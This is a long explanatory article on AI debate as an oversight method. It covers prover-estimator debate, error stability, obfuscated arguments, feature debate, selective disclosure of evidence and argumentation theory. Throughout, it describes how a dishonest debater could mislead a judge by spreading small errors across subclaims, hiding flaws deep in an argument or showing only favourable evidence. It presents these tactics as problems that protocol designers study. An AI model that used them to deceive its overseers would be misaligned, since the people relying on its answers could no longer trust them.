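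This is a bet at odds that Bob sets. When Alice says "too low", she in effect buys, for p, a ticket worth 1 if the claim comes out true. When she says "too high", she sells Bob the same ticket at the same price. Suppose human judges would accept a claim about a trial 70% of the time, but Bob gives it a probability of 95%. Alice says "too high" and the stake is 1. She loses 0.05 if the judge accepts the claim and wins 0.95 if the judge rejects it, so she gains 0.25 on average. If Bob had said 70%, she would have gained nothing on average by betting either way.

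The bets before the last one test whether Bob's figures agree with each other. If he gives a claim a probability of 30% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 80% for the claim, Alice can profit by saying that 30% is too low.

An overconfident estimator therefore loses, but only if Alice can tell which way he is wrong. If she can't distinguish promising drugs from unpromising ones, Bob can safely give them all 70%, even if a better-informed opponent would know that some deserve 95%. Alice never states a probability. The protocol's guarantees also apply to yes-or-no questions, and Bob's probabilities express doubt about which parts of the argument are true. To use the protocol for a claim that a drug has a 70% chance of working, organisers would have to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the evidence supports a probability above 60%.

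### One bad interval in a hundred

In the argument about factors, Bob can now win without finding a factor. He assigns a probability of 0% to the claim that the number is prime. He says that exactly one of Alice's 100 intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each interval has a 99% chance of containing no factor. Every random draw contains one false subclaim, so the 99% for each interval is consistent with his 0% for the whole argument.

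It matters that Bob can say how the subclaims are related. If he had given each of them 99% and treated them as independent, their combined probability would have been about 37%, and Alice would have made money by saying that 0% was too low.

Suppose Bob gives an interval a 99% chance of being clear, and Alice picks it and says his figure is too low. The interval is almost certainly clear, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point, or 1/q for q subclaims. Alice has a 99% chance of winning 0.01 times the stake and a 1% chance of losing 0.99 times the stake, so her expected gain is zero. If she divides the interval into 100 smaller ones, Bob gives each a 99.99% chance of being clear, and his typical error shrinks to 1/q².

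This defence fails if Alice knows the factors, perhaps because she made the number by multiplying two primes. She can then avoid the bad interval and win every bet that Bob's 99% is too low. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) raised this case. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

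### How far one error can spread

The protocol makes an honest Alice's task harder, because a dishonest Bob can spread his doubts over many subclaims. Suppose the debaters agree that the drug works if most of 12 published studies are sound and support it. Alice correctly says that eight meet both conditions. If the judge rejects two of those eight, only six are left, which isn't a majority.

Bob wants to make the drug look doubtful. He divides the eight studies into four pairs and says that each pair has a 16% chance of being the one that fails, and that there is a 36% chance that none fails. Each study then has an 84% chance of being sound, which seems reasonable, but the claim that the drug works has only a 36% chance of being true. An error of 16 percentage points in each study's probability has produced an error of 64 points in the probability of the conclusion.

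Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors can grow by no more than a factor of ρ in this way. When no subclaim's probability is wrong by more than ε, the conclusion's probability can be wrong by at most ρε, however the errors are related. For the eight studies, ρ is 4. Li and colleagues get the same number for any large collection of papers when two thirds support a claim and a majority decides. Here are some other arguments:

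| Argument | Failures needed to defeat it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 12 studies, and all 12 support it | 6 of 12 | 2 |
| Most of 12 studies, and 8 support it | 2 of 8 | 4 |
| A chain of 10 required steps | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Most of 99 studies, and 50 support it | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A chain of 1,000 required steps | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 |

In a chain of 1,000 steps, Bob can give every step a 99.9% probability and still give the conclusion 0%, as he did with the intervals. This is useful when Alice is lying, but it also lets Bob resist a correct proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it natural to demand stability when the evidence depends on judgement. They compare this requirement to the sensitivity analysis in a medical meta-analysis, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

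#### Why the stakes rise

The stakes have to grow at each round because Bob can make his errors smaller as the debate goes on. Suppose Alice's argument has two levels, each with a ρ of 4, followed by the human check. The bets have stakes of 1/16, 1/4 and 1, and the reward for the opening draw is 1/64. The drug works, but Bob gives it 36% instead of 100%. He can do any of the following:

- He tells the truth about the studies. His figures then disagree with his opening 36%, and Alice wins 0.64 × 1/16 = 0.04.
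- He gives each study 84%, which agrees with the 36%, but tells the truth about the evidence for the study Alice picks. She wins 0.16 × 1/4 = 0.04.
- He spreads the error again, giving each piece of evidence 96%. The human judge then finds that the piece Alice picked is sound, and she wins 0.04 × 1 = 0.04.

Bob's error shrinks by a factor of four each time he spreads it, but the stake grows by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying. His low opening figure does reduce Alice's chance of getting the opening reward, which reduces his loss by 0.64 × 1/64 = 0.01. Overall, lying leaves him 0.03 worse off. If every stake had been 1, he could have cut the penalty for his lie from 0.64 to 0.04 by hiding it deeper in the argument.

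#### The 2026 revision

Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026, replacing the stability condition and the rewards and proofs that depend on it. The 2025 condition required errors to shrink from one level to the next. It also limited only the error in each probability given the earlier random draws, so it didn't cover cases where Bob makes studies fail in pairs. The revised condition allows any pattern of errors and lets them grow by a factor of ρ.

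The revised proofs also use Bob's overall probability for the subclaim Alice picks. The earlier protocol used his probability given the draws so far, which can be misleading. In the factoring example, the draws might clear the first 99 intervals. Bob's probability that the last interval is clear, given those draws, would then be 0%, although the actual chance is 99%. Alice could bet against the 0% without knowing anything about the factors.

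### What honesty earns

Suppose an argument has d levels and is ρ-stable at each, and Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice then earns at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, however powerful or dishonest Bob is. This is the completeness result. With two levels and a ρ of 4, it comes to 1/64, which is what she gets from the opening draw if Bob is honest too.

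The soundness result limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average reward below

c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. An Alice who always gives the wrong answer therefore earns almost nothing.

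Together, these results describe what should happen if Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Alice gives the wrong answer on fewer than 5% of questions if at most 1% of questions lack a stable argument, at most 1% lack a stable argument that she can answer throughout, and both debaters play close enough to their best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so he has time to adapt to her strategy.

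The limit applies to the average over many questions, so the judge can't use it to decide who is right in a particular debate. Developers can compare Alice's average reward with the expected amount to see whether training has worked, but they can't tell from this which answers are wrong.

#### How large Bob has to be

In the revised proof, the size of the Bob who achieves this grows in proportion to

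q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. Part of Bob's computation consists of running Alice's own strategy. The formula grows steadily with the length of the question but explosively with the number of subclaims, because Bob needs a probability for each of their 2^q combinations. For 12 studies, 2^(3q) is already about 69 billion. This is an upper limit, and real models may need far less, but Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only if she uses few subclaims at each level.

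The proof constructs Bob by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations, then correcting him whenever Alice could tell his answers from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which take too much computation to find. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but gives developers no practical way to build him.

Training also needs enough debates to reveal the difference between honesty and dishonesty. The number needed grows roughly as ρ^d. For five levels of 12 subclaims and a ρ of 4, it is on the order of a thousand, compared with 248,832 claims at the bottom of the full argument. Noise can raise the number sharply. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward in this case is only 1/4,096. If she also bets on claims that Bob rates at 50%, she wins or loses half a point each time the human judge rules, and detecting a difference of 1/4,096 at two standard errors would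 take about 17 million debates.

This method doesn't help with long proofs. If Alice keeps halving a proof of 1,024 required steps, each split has a ρ of 2. After ten splits, ρ^d is 1,024, the same as the number of steps.

#### Doing without the probabilities

For stable arguments, Li and colleagues found that Bob doesn't need to give probabilities. In their protocol, if Alice falsely claims that most of the 12 studies support the drug and names eight as supporting it, at least two of the eight must be bad. Bob picks one of the eight at random, so he has at least a one in four chance of choosing a bad one. Over five levels, his chance of reaching a claim that a human can recognise as false is at least 1 in 1,024, so the organisers have to repeat the debate a few thousand times to be fairly sure of catching Alice.

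This protocol encourages honesty in a stronger sense than prover-estimator debate does. On every individual question, each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Bob can also follow the same simple procedure against every opponent.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers with no known structure. Any such protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find a false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano's experiments in 2020 had led them to a similar suspicion, that people could trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument was small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

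### Knowledge without a compact argument

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it shouldn't change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. A protocol can easily be safe if it rejects every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the honest arguments that look like them. For that, the debaters would need a stable, compact argument for most of what they know, and Barnes doubted they would always have one.

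One of her counterexamples is unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without being shown matching texts. The model may know what a sentence means without having separate reasons that a judge could check. People know things this way too. Barnes and Christiano think experts can rightly be 90% confident on many more questions than those where they can justify that confidence to a layperson step by step. An experienced doctor might be right to give the drug a 70% chance because of how similar drugs have turned out, but struggle to break that experience into 12 separate pieces of evidence.

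Barnes would prefer a protocol that accounts for whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so a long proof with no known mistake deserves more trust than a long list of unsearched intervals. Prover-estimator debate does not use this difference.

Irving agreed with Barnes and said that he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. He added a third requirement, that Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims. Without this requirement, she could rewrite almost any question in an algebraic form that has plenty of independent evidence, none of which she could evaluate.

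Jacob Pfau suggested a test in the same discussion. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't. They argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater then has to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

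#### When the evidence isn't independent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify a large class of questions that have stable arguments. If every human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can replace each judgement with a majority vote over those pieces, so that a few errors make no difference.

The debate doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Suppose the eight favourable studies all took their data from one faulty patient registry. Alice's argument looks stable, because two of the eight would have to fail before it collapsed, but the faulty registry makes all eight wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability affects only whether an honest Alice can win, so a lack of stability doesn't help a dishonest Alice. But if the organisers rely on majority votes to make arguments stable, mistaken assumptions about independence can lead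 them to accept a false conclusion.

### Stability in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and works in an isolated data centre. The sketch relies on debate to keep the agent's answers correct most of the time, and it assumes that a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster.

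The sketch compares debate with an ideal process, impractical to run, in which human judges, or a model of them, consider every possible argument and counterargument. Developers hope that a trained debater will give the same answers as this process, but training never reaches a perfect equilibrium, so the answers will match a slightly altered version of it. The case therefore needs to show that small changes in the probabilities wouldn't change the conclusions. UK AISI left the box for evidence of this claim blank in its diagram of the argument.

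UK AISI hopes that a lack of stable arguments would make debate less useful but not unsafe, because the system would give no answer to questions that lack them. Debate would be much help to a research company only if enough of the company's important questions had stable arguments, and the sketch lists this as an open problem.

The safety case has other gaps that stability wouldn't fill. Alice could use "benefit" to mean fewer deaths in one subclaim and shorter hospital stays in another, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Some debate protocols let an opponent cross-examine earlier statements to expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

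Systematic human errors are another problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that people's answers to related questions may contradict each other. If people approve each of eight studies but would reject the conclusion that follows from them, Bob has no safe set of probabilities. Alice can bet against him either for disagreeing with the human judge or for contradicting himself. Irving replied that such errors could spoil even the full process that debate is meant to speed up, and called this a big issue.

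### Training models with the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions with known answers about long reading passages. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. Stronger models replaced the human judge in deciding whether the final subclaims were true.

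The estimator didn't become reliably better calibrated. Its Brier score varied widely throughout training, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and it behaved much like the original model. In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

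Guan and Hou conclude that models won't necessarily learn to follow incentives that are good in theory, and argue that larger models alone wouldn't solve the problem. Their experiment can't establish the second point, because models this small had trouble with the basic task of breaking a claim into relevant parts. They also trained the estimator with a Brier score against the stronger models' answers, instead of the bets with the prover that the theory uses, so the training didn't fully test the theory's rewards.

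The debates were too short to test obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the mistake, and Guan and Hou didn't include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They suggest first making the judge's rulings reliable and training the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims until its calibration improves. They would train both sides together and try obfuscated arguments only after that.

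## Does honesty still win when each side chooses which evidence to show?

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false. Suppose the judge has time to read only one or two trials from each side. Alice and Bob both report their trials accurately, but each picks the ones that support their own side. Whether a debater who gives an honest probability wins then depends on how much evidence the judge can read and what the judge assumes about the trials neither side showed.

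### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this problem in a deliberately simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question also has an answer between 0 and 1, which can be a probability. The debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see every feature. They state their answers at the same time.
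2. A random draw decides who argues first.
3. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N of them.
4. The judge starts from a correct prior, updates it on the revealed features and arrives at an estimate of the answer.
5. Each debater's reward is the opponent's distance from that estimate minus their own.

The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check that feature and punish the liar. So debaters can mislead only by choosing what to reveal.

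If Alice says 70%, Bob says 95% and the judge ends at 60%, Alice is 10 points away and Bob is 35, so she wins by 25 points. Absolute error doesn't push them towards 100% here, because they can predict the judge's final estimate and aim for it. This scoring favours honesty only if the judge ends up near the truth.

The order of speaking can matter, because nobody can respond to the last item of evidence. Suppose that with best play the judge ends at 60% if the debater with the higher answer speaks last, and at 40% if the debater with the lower answer does. The order is random, so a debater's expected distance from the judge is the average of their answer's distances from 40% and 60%. That average is 10 points for every answer in that range and more for any answer outside it. A debater who honestly answers 70% averages 20 points and loses. Kovařík and Carey prove that, in general, the optimal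 answers are exactly those between the two possible final beliefs.

A debate needs to be long enough for either debater to reveal every feature the answer depends on without the other's help. If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the judge reaches the truth, and the honest answer is the only optimal one. But for some questions that depend on N + 1 features, the winning answer is off by one half on average, and for others it can be completely wrong.

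### Adding up the pros and cons

Many questions call for weighing separate points for and against. By Bayes' rule, a trial result multiplies the odds that the drug works by

P(result if the drug works) / P(result if it doesn't).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If an item's strength is the logarithm of that ratio, the judge's final log-odds is the starting log-odds plus the strength of each item. With natural logarithms, a result that is about 2.7 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't has a strength of +1. The sum is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the drug works. Adding the strengths of two papers about the same patients would count the same evidence twice.

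Suppose the judge starts at even odds (a log-odds of 0). Three items favour the drug, each with a strength of +1, and two count against it, with strengths of −2 and −0.2. Each side shows its strongest items first. By the third round, the side arguing against the drug has no evidence left, so it reveals something irrelevant.

| Items per side | Log-odds | Judge's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
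| 2 | 2 − 2.2 = −0.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 3 − 2.2 = 0.8 | 69% |

The honest answer is 69%, the probability that all the evidence together supports. In the one-item debate, the judge ends at 27%, which is 42 points below the honest answer. The honest debater therefore loses to every lower answer, even 0%, which is only 27 points from the judge's. With two items each, she beats 0% but still loses to anything from 22% to 68%. The order of speaking makes no difference because the strengths of the items add up. Kovařík and Carey show that the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the number the judge will reach, so training on the one-item debate would teach both to say 27%.

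A debater who overconfidently claimed 95% would also lose this debate, but only because the strongest single item counts against the drug. If every item pointed the other way with the same strength, the full evidence would support 31% and the one-item debate would end at 73%. A short debate favours the side with the strongest single item, whether that makes the judge too confident in the drug or too doubtful of it.

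The judge's error depends on the difference between what the two sides leave out. After one round, the favourable side has left out 2 units of evidence and the other side has left out 0.2, so the judge's log-odds is 1.8 too low. If both sides had left out the same amount, the judge would have been right even without seeing most of the evidence.

If debaters show their strongest items first, the judge can also work out how strong the missing evidence could be. Suppose the judge knows after two rounds that exactly one item is left. It can't be stronger than the last item its side showed, so it adds at most 1 or subtracts at most 0.2. The full evidence must therefore support a probability between 40% and 69%. Organisers would have to require this order, since a debater with a fixed number of turns scores the same in any order.

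Short debates also work well when a few features largely determine the answer. Suppose the first feature can move the answer by at most 50 percentage points, the second by at most 25, and so on, and each argument halves the uncertainty about one feature. Kovařík and Carey's proof then implies that 21 rounds bring the judge within about 6 points of the truth, whatever the opponent does.

### Unfair questions, swings and distractions

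Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which feature debate does especially badly.

A question is unfair if one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose a drug counts as safe only if it is safe for all ten groups of patients, and the judge initially gives it an independent 50% chance of being safe for each group. The drug is in fact safe for all ten. With five turns each, Alice shows that it is safe for five groups, and Bob presents irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know about the other five groups and so gives the drug a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, or about 3%, which means Alice's correct answer of 100% loses to Bob's answer of 0%.

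In an unstable debate, the judge's belief can change completely with each new piece of evidence. Suppose each of ten mutations reverses a drug's effect, from helpful to harmful or back, and 1% of patients have each one. The judge thinks there is a 91% chance that the drug will help a certain patient. When one debater reveals that the patient has the first mutation, this falls to 8%. When the other reveals the second, it rises to 93%. A patient with all ten mutations would be extremely rare, but a judge with mistaken priors could change their mind this sharply in ordinary cases. In other unstable debates, the judge's belief doesn't move until the end. If patients had a 50% chance of having each mutation, the judge would stay at 50% until somebody revealed the last one.

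Distracting evidence raises a doubt that takes time to answer. Bob might reveal that the laboratory behind a key trial lost its licence that year. Alice can show that a different laboratory handled the samples, but this uses up one of her turns. If a single doubt takes four facts to answer, Bob can use up her turns with few of his own, and the judge goes with a first impression.

Organisers can catch some of these failures by running the same debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 40% with one order and 60% with the other, at least one result must be 10 or more points from the truth, so Kovařík and Carey treat a large gap as a warning. In the model, the last speaker has the advantage, but in real debates the first speaker may gain from framing the question.

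A small gap is much weaker evidence that a debate is working. The one-item debate about the drug ends at 27% in either order, which is 42 points too low. The debate about the ten patient groups ends at 3% in either order. The test detects debates whose result depends on who speaks last, but it misses those where the limit on evidence hurts one side more than the other.

### What the judge can infer from what is missing

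The judge in feature debate treats each piece of evidence as if it had turned up by chance, and so ignores the debaters' motives for choosing it. A more suspicious judge would do better with the ten patient groups. That judge would reason that Bob could have won by naming one unsafe group but talked about something else, so there probably isn't one.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how well people make this kind of correction. They recruited 414 students in New York and made each one a sender or a receiver. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal chances and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and all the drawn balls, then chose which to show, up to a limit of one or three. Senders earned more when receivers gave a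 higher probability of red. A lottery based on the Brier score rewarded receivers for honest reports.

When the sender had only one ball to show, receivers who saw an A put the probability of red at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a ball picked at random. When the sender had chosen the ball from 50, the average was 64%, so receivers allowed for the selection, but not enough. Fifty balls from the yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball available, seeing an A would leave the probability at about 50%.

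When senders could show three balls out of 50, about one in six showed their best balls if the urn was red but often their worst if it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, against 65 for senders who always showed their best. This restraint made the messages more informative than theory predicts. Developers can't count on AI debaters to show the same restraint, because training on the debate's score would favour always showing the best balls. The experiment also had no opponent who could show the other balls, so it resembles consultancy more than debate.

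Selecting evidence can make it more informative. In an experiment by Farina and colleagues, senders showed receivers three balls from an urn. The correlation between the urn's colour and an ideal receiver's guess was 0.73 when senders had only three balls, and 0.82 when they chose from ten. If even the best three of ten balls include a C, the urn is probably yellow. With 50 balls to choose from, the correlation fell to 0.39, and in theory it falls to zero as the supply grows. Receivers always knew how many balls the sender had, so they could allow for the selection, but a judge who doesn't know how many trials exist can't make the same correction.

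#### Numbering the trials in advance

A judge can learn more from one item by fixing the order of the evidence beforehand. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) credit this idea to Fishman and Hagerty. Suppose a drug starts with a 50% chance of working, and each of five trials points the right way 70% of the time. A debater who wants the judge to believe the drug works may show one favourable trial.

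A naive judge who sees a favourable trial becomes 70% confident that the drug works, whichever trial it is. A judge who knows that the debater picked the trial from five reaches only 55%, because at least one of the five will usually be favourable even if the drug fails. Suppose instead that the judge numbers the trials and assumes that any trial before the one shown was unfavourable. The judge's confidence is then 70% if the debater shows trial 1, 50% for trial 2 and 30% for trial 3. The debater does best by showing the first favourable trial, so the judge reads only one trial but correctly infers the results of the earlier ones.

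### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

A side with far more evidence has more freedom in choosing what to show, and a judge can test for that freedom. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. The politician believes that 32 of 40 past increases point one way and 8 the other, but doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists know every case, and each has to argue for an assigned side by showing four examples. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the eight accurate examples alone.

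But suppose the politician announces in advance that examples from countries with seven letters in their names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have four that qualify than an economist with 8.

A random ranking uses the same idea more systematically. Before the debate, the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible set of four examples for each economist. Each economist submits the highest-ranked set they can truthfully show, and the higher rank wins. The number of sets of four is

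- C(32, 4) = 35,960 for the better-supplied side,
- C(8, 4) = 70 for the other side.

Each of these 36,030 sets is equally likely to rank highest, and 70 of them belong to the wrong side, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. If each economist could show only one example, the same rule would fail 20% of the time. Larger sets increase the advantage of the side with more examples, but the rule quickly gets worse as the two sides' supplies become more equal.

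| Examples on each side | Sets of four on each side | Wrong side wins, one example shown | Wrong side wins, four shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 8 | 35,960 and 70 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 28 and 12 | 20,475 and 495 | 30% | 2.4% |
| 24 and 16 | 10,626 and 1,820 | 40% | 14.6% |
| 21 and 19 | 5,985 and 3,876 | 47.5% | 39.3% |

Heckett and Conitzer found an even more accurate rule for debaters who know each other's evidence. The politician randomly highlights about one set in 220, and a highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted sets, a coin toss made in advance decides which one wins. When one economist has 32 examples and the other has 8, the economist with 32 has about 160 highlighted sets on average, and the other usually has none. If the economist with 8 does have one, the other can almost certainly find a set that beats it. The rule therefore picks the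 right side more than 99.99% of the time. With 24 examples against 16, it could fail in up to about 11% of debates.

When debaters don't know each other's evidence, no rule can always keep the chance of error low. Heckett and Conitzer construct a case in which any rule's chance of error is at least half the ratio of the weaker side's options to the stronger side's. The random ranking's guarantee is therefore close to the best possible in that setting.

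Both rules also work only if the judge keeps a promise to follow them. After the economists show their examples, the politician has to pick the higher-ranked set even if the other one sounds more convincing. If a debater could talk the politician out of the rule, having more evidence would no longer be an advantage.

#### A winner but no probability

The random ranking shows which side has more examples, but not whether they split 32 to 8 or 24 to 16. Organisers could estimate each side's share from its win rate by repeating the debate with new random rankings and one example per side. A side with 32 of the 40 examples would win 80% of the time, and a side with 24 would win 60%, because each debate amounts to drawing one example at random from everything the two debaters know.

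Even that share isn't the probability that a claim is true. In the drug example, three items favour the drug and two count against it, so the favourable side would win 60% of debates with one item each. It would still win 60% if the strongest unfavourable item were −4 instead of −2, although the full evidence would then support a probability of only 23%. Counting items gives a large randomised trial the same weight as a small survey. Debaters also get no credit for saying 70% under these rules, since each argues for one side.

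### When opposed interests bring out the truth

Economists have long asked when a decision maker can rely on people who have a stake in the outcome. A single interested party may be enough if the decision maker is suspicious and the party can prove whatever is true. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are, and buyers assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't mention. The seller of the best product proves its quality. Buyers then know that a silent seller has something worse, so the seller of the second-best product has a reason to speak up, and so on down to the worst. In practice, people often withhold evidence anyway. When senders in Farina and colleagues' experiment could show every ball they had, they showed only about two thirds of them.

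Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant issues and the parties' preferences. When the decision maker lacks these advantages, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for the lack if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the underlying condition by saying that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

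Debate meets this condition when there is no limit on evidence. The debater with the higher answer shows any favourable trial that would raise the judge's belief, and the opponent shows any unfavourable trial that would lower it. In the drug example, the judge ends at 69% without needing to be suspicious of anyone. If each side can show only one item, the debater arguing for the drug still wants to reveal the other two trials but has no turns left. The two sides are as strongly opposed as before, but the limit on evidence keeps the judge from learning the truth.

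#### Two arguments about five trials

Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how well a judge can do under such a limit. In their model, adapted here to the drug, five equally important trials each favour one side, and the right verdict is whatever most of them support. The debaters know all five results and can't lie about them, but the judge can hear only two in total. The results can combine in 32 ways, and each rule for the debate gives the wrong verdict in some of them.

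| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Alice wins if she can show any two favourable trials | 10 |
| Alice wins if she can show two of trials 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one trial at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| Alice shows one trial and Bob replies with another, under the best rule | 3 |

Under the best rule, the replies that count for Bob depend on what Alice shows. If she shows trial 1, for example, Bob can win only by showing trial 2. Trial 3 would be equally good evidence against the drug, but if he shows it, the judge assumes that trial 2 favoured Alice. The judge therefore learns about two trials from Bob's one reply.

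People seem to follow a similar convention. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to argue that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with equally good evidence from Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok has no bearing on the question. If a student cited Brussels instead, the audience might wonder whether education had got worse in Manila too.

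#### Claims that the opponent can challenge

The judge can avoid every mistake if Alice may make a claim about evidence without showing it. She names three trials that she says favour the drug, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them doesn't. If three trials do favour it, she can name those and Bob can't win. If only two do, at least one of the trials she names doesn't, and Bob can point to it. The judge only has to check the trial Bob points to.

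This also works for the minimum wage. One economist lists 21 of the 40 increases as supporting their side, and the other has to find one that doesn't. If the opponent can recognise a false entry, the judge reaches the right verdict every time, even at 21 against 19, where the random ranking fails 39% of the time. One economist could also label all 40 increases and let the other dispute any label, which would give the judge the exact count from one check. Feature debate doesn't allow such claims, and Kovařík and Carey suggest that they may be critical to making debate work.

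For the drug, the honest debater could list all five items with their strengths, say that there is nothing else, and add them up to get 69%. The opponent would have to name a missing item or dispute a strength. A missing item is easy to prove, but a dispute about whether a trial's strength is −2 or −2.3 is much harder to settle, and it brings back the problem of small errors adding up across an argument.

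Sometimes the opponent can't prove that evidence is missing but can raise the suspicion. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two parties look for evidence and choose what to disclose. One party can then question the other to suggest that they have withheld something. The questioner wants the other party to fail, so the questions trip up some honest parties as well as deceitful ones. In the model, cross-examination only moves some of the errors from one party to the other, without lowering the total chance of a wrong verdict. It also makes the evidence that parties find less likely to win the case, so they search less and verdicts get worse.

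Letting the witness's own lawyer ask further questions corrects much of this. For any given evidence, wrong verdicts are then rarer than with no questioning at all. In a debate about the drug, if Bob is allowed to suggest that Alice has left out a trial, she should have a turn to answer him. Fluet and Lanzi find that even with this safeguard, questioning discourages the search for evidence, so its overall value depends on whether the debaters already have the evidence or must find it.

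## What can argumentation theory tell a judge about weighing uncertain arguments?

Suppose Bob argues that a trial shows the drug works. Alice replies that the researchers stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. Bob answers that they planned the stopping rule in advance and corrected for it. The judge finds all three arguments plausible but not certain, and has to work out how much weight to give Bob's first argument in light of the other two.

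### Which arguments stand

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed analysing disputes like this as graphs. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. The analysis uses only the arrows, not the content of the arguments. If Bob's first argument is b, Alice's reply is a, and Bob's answer to her is c, then a attacks b and c attacks a.

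There are several rules for deciding which arguments stand. A cautious one is grounded acceptance, which Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, define with a procedure like this:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Accept any other argument if the arguments accepted so far attack all of its attackers.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

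Nothing attacks c, so the judge accepts it. The judge also accepts b, because c attacks a, the only attacker of b. If the dispute were just two arguments attacking each other, the rule would accept neither.

These verdicts are all-or-nothing. If Bob had no answer, Alice's reply would defeat his argument completely, even if the judge thought the reply was probably wrong.

### Adding probabilities

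Li, Oren and Norman dealt with this in 2011 by letting the judge be unsure which arguments belong in the graph. Researchers call this the constellation approach. Suppose b has a 90% chance of being sound when considered alone, and a has a 60% chance. Bob's argument stands if b is sound and a isn't, which has a probability of

0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

Now add c, with a 50% chance of being sound. Alice's reply defeats b only if a is sound and c isn't, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The chance that b stands rises to

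0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63.

In general, the judge lists every possible graph (eight if there are three uncertain arguments), applies Dung's rule to each, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which b stands.

The 63% is the probability that Bob's argument stands, not that the drug works. The drug may work even if the argument fails. If the drug has an 85% chance of working when the argument stands and a 50% chance when it fails, the judge's credence that the drug works should be 0.63 × 0.85 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 72%.

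Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the arguments are independent. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) makes this assumption for most of its results, as does much of the field. Without it, the probability that b stands could be anywhere from 40% to 90% given the same three figures. It is 40% if a and b are both sound whenever c isn't, and 90% if c is sound only when a is, and b is unsound only when a is sound and c isn't.

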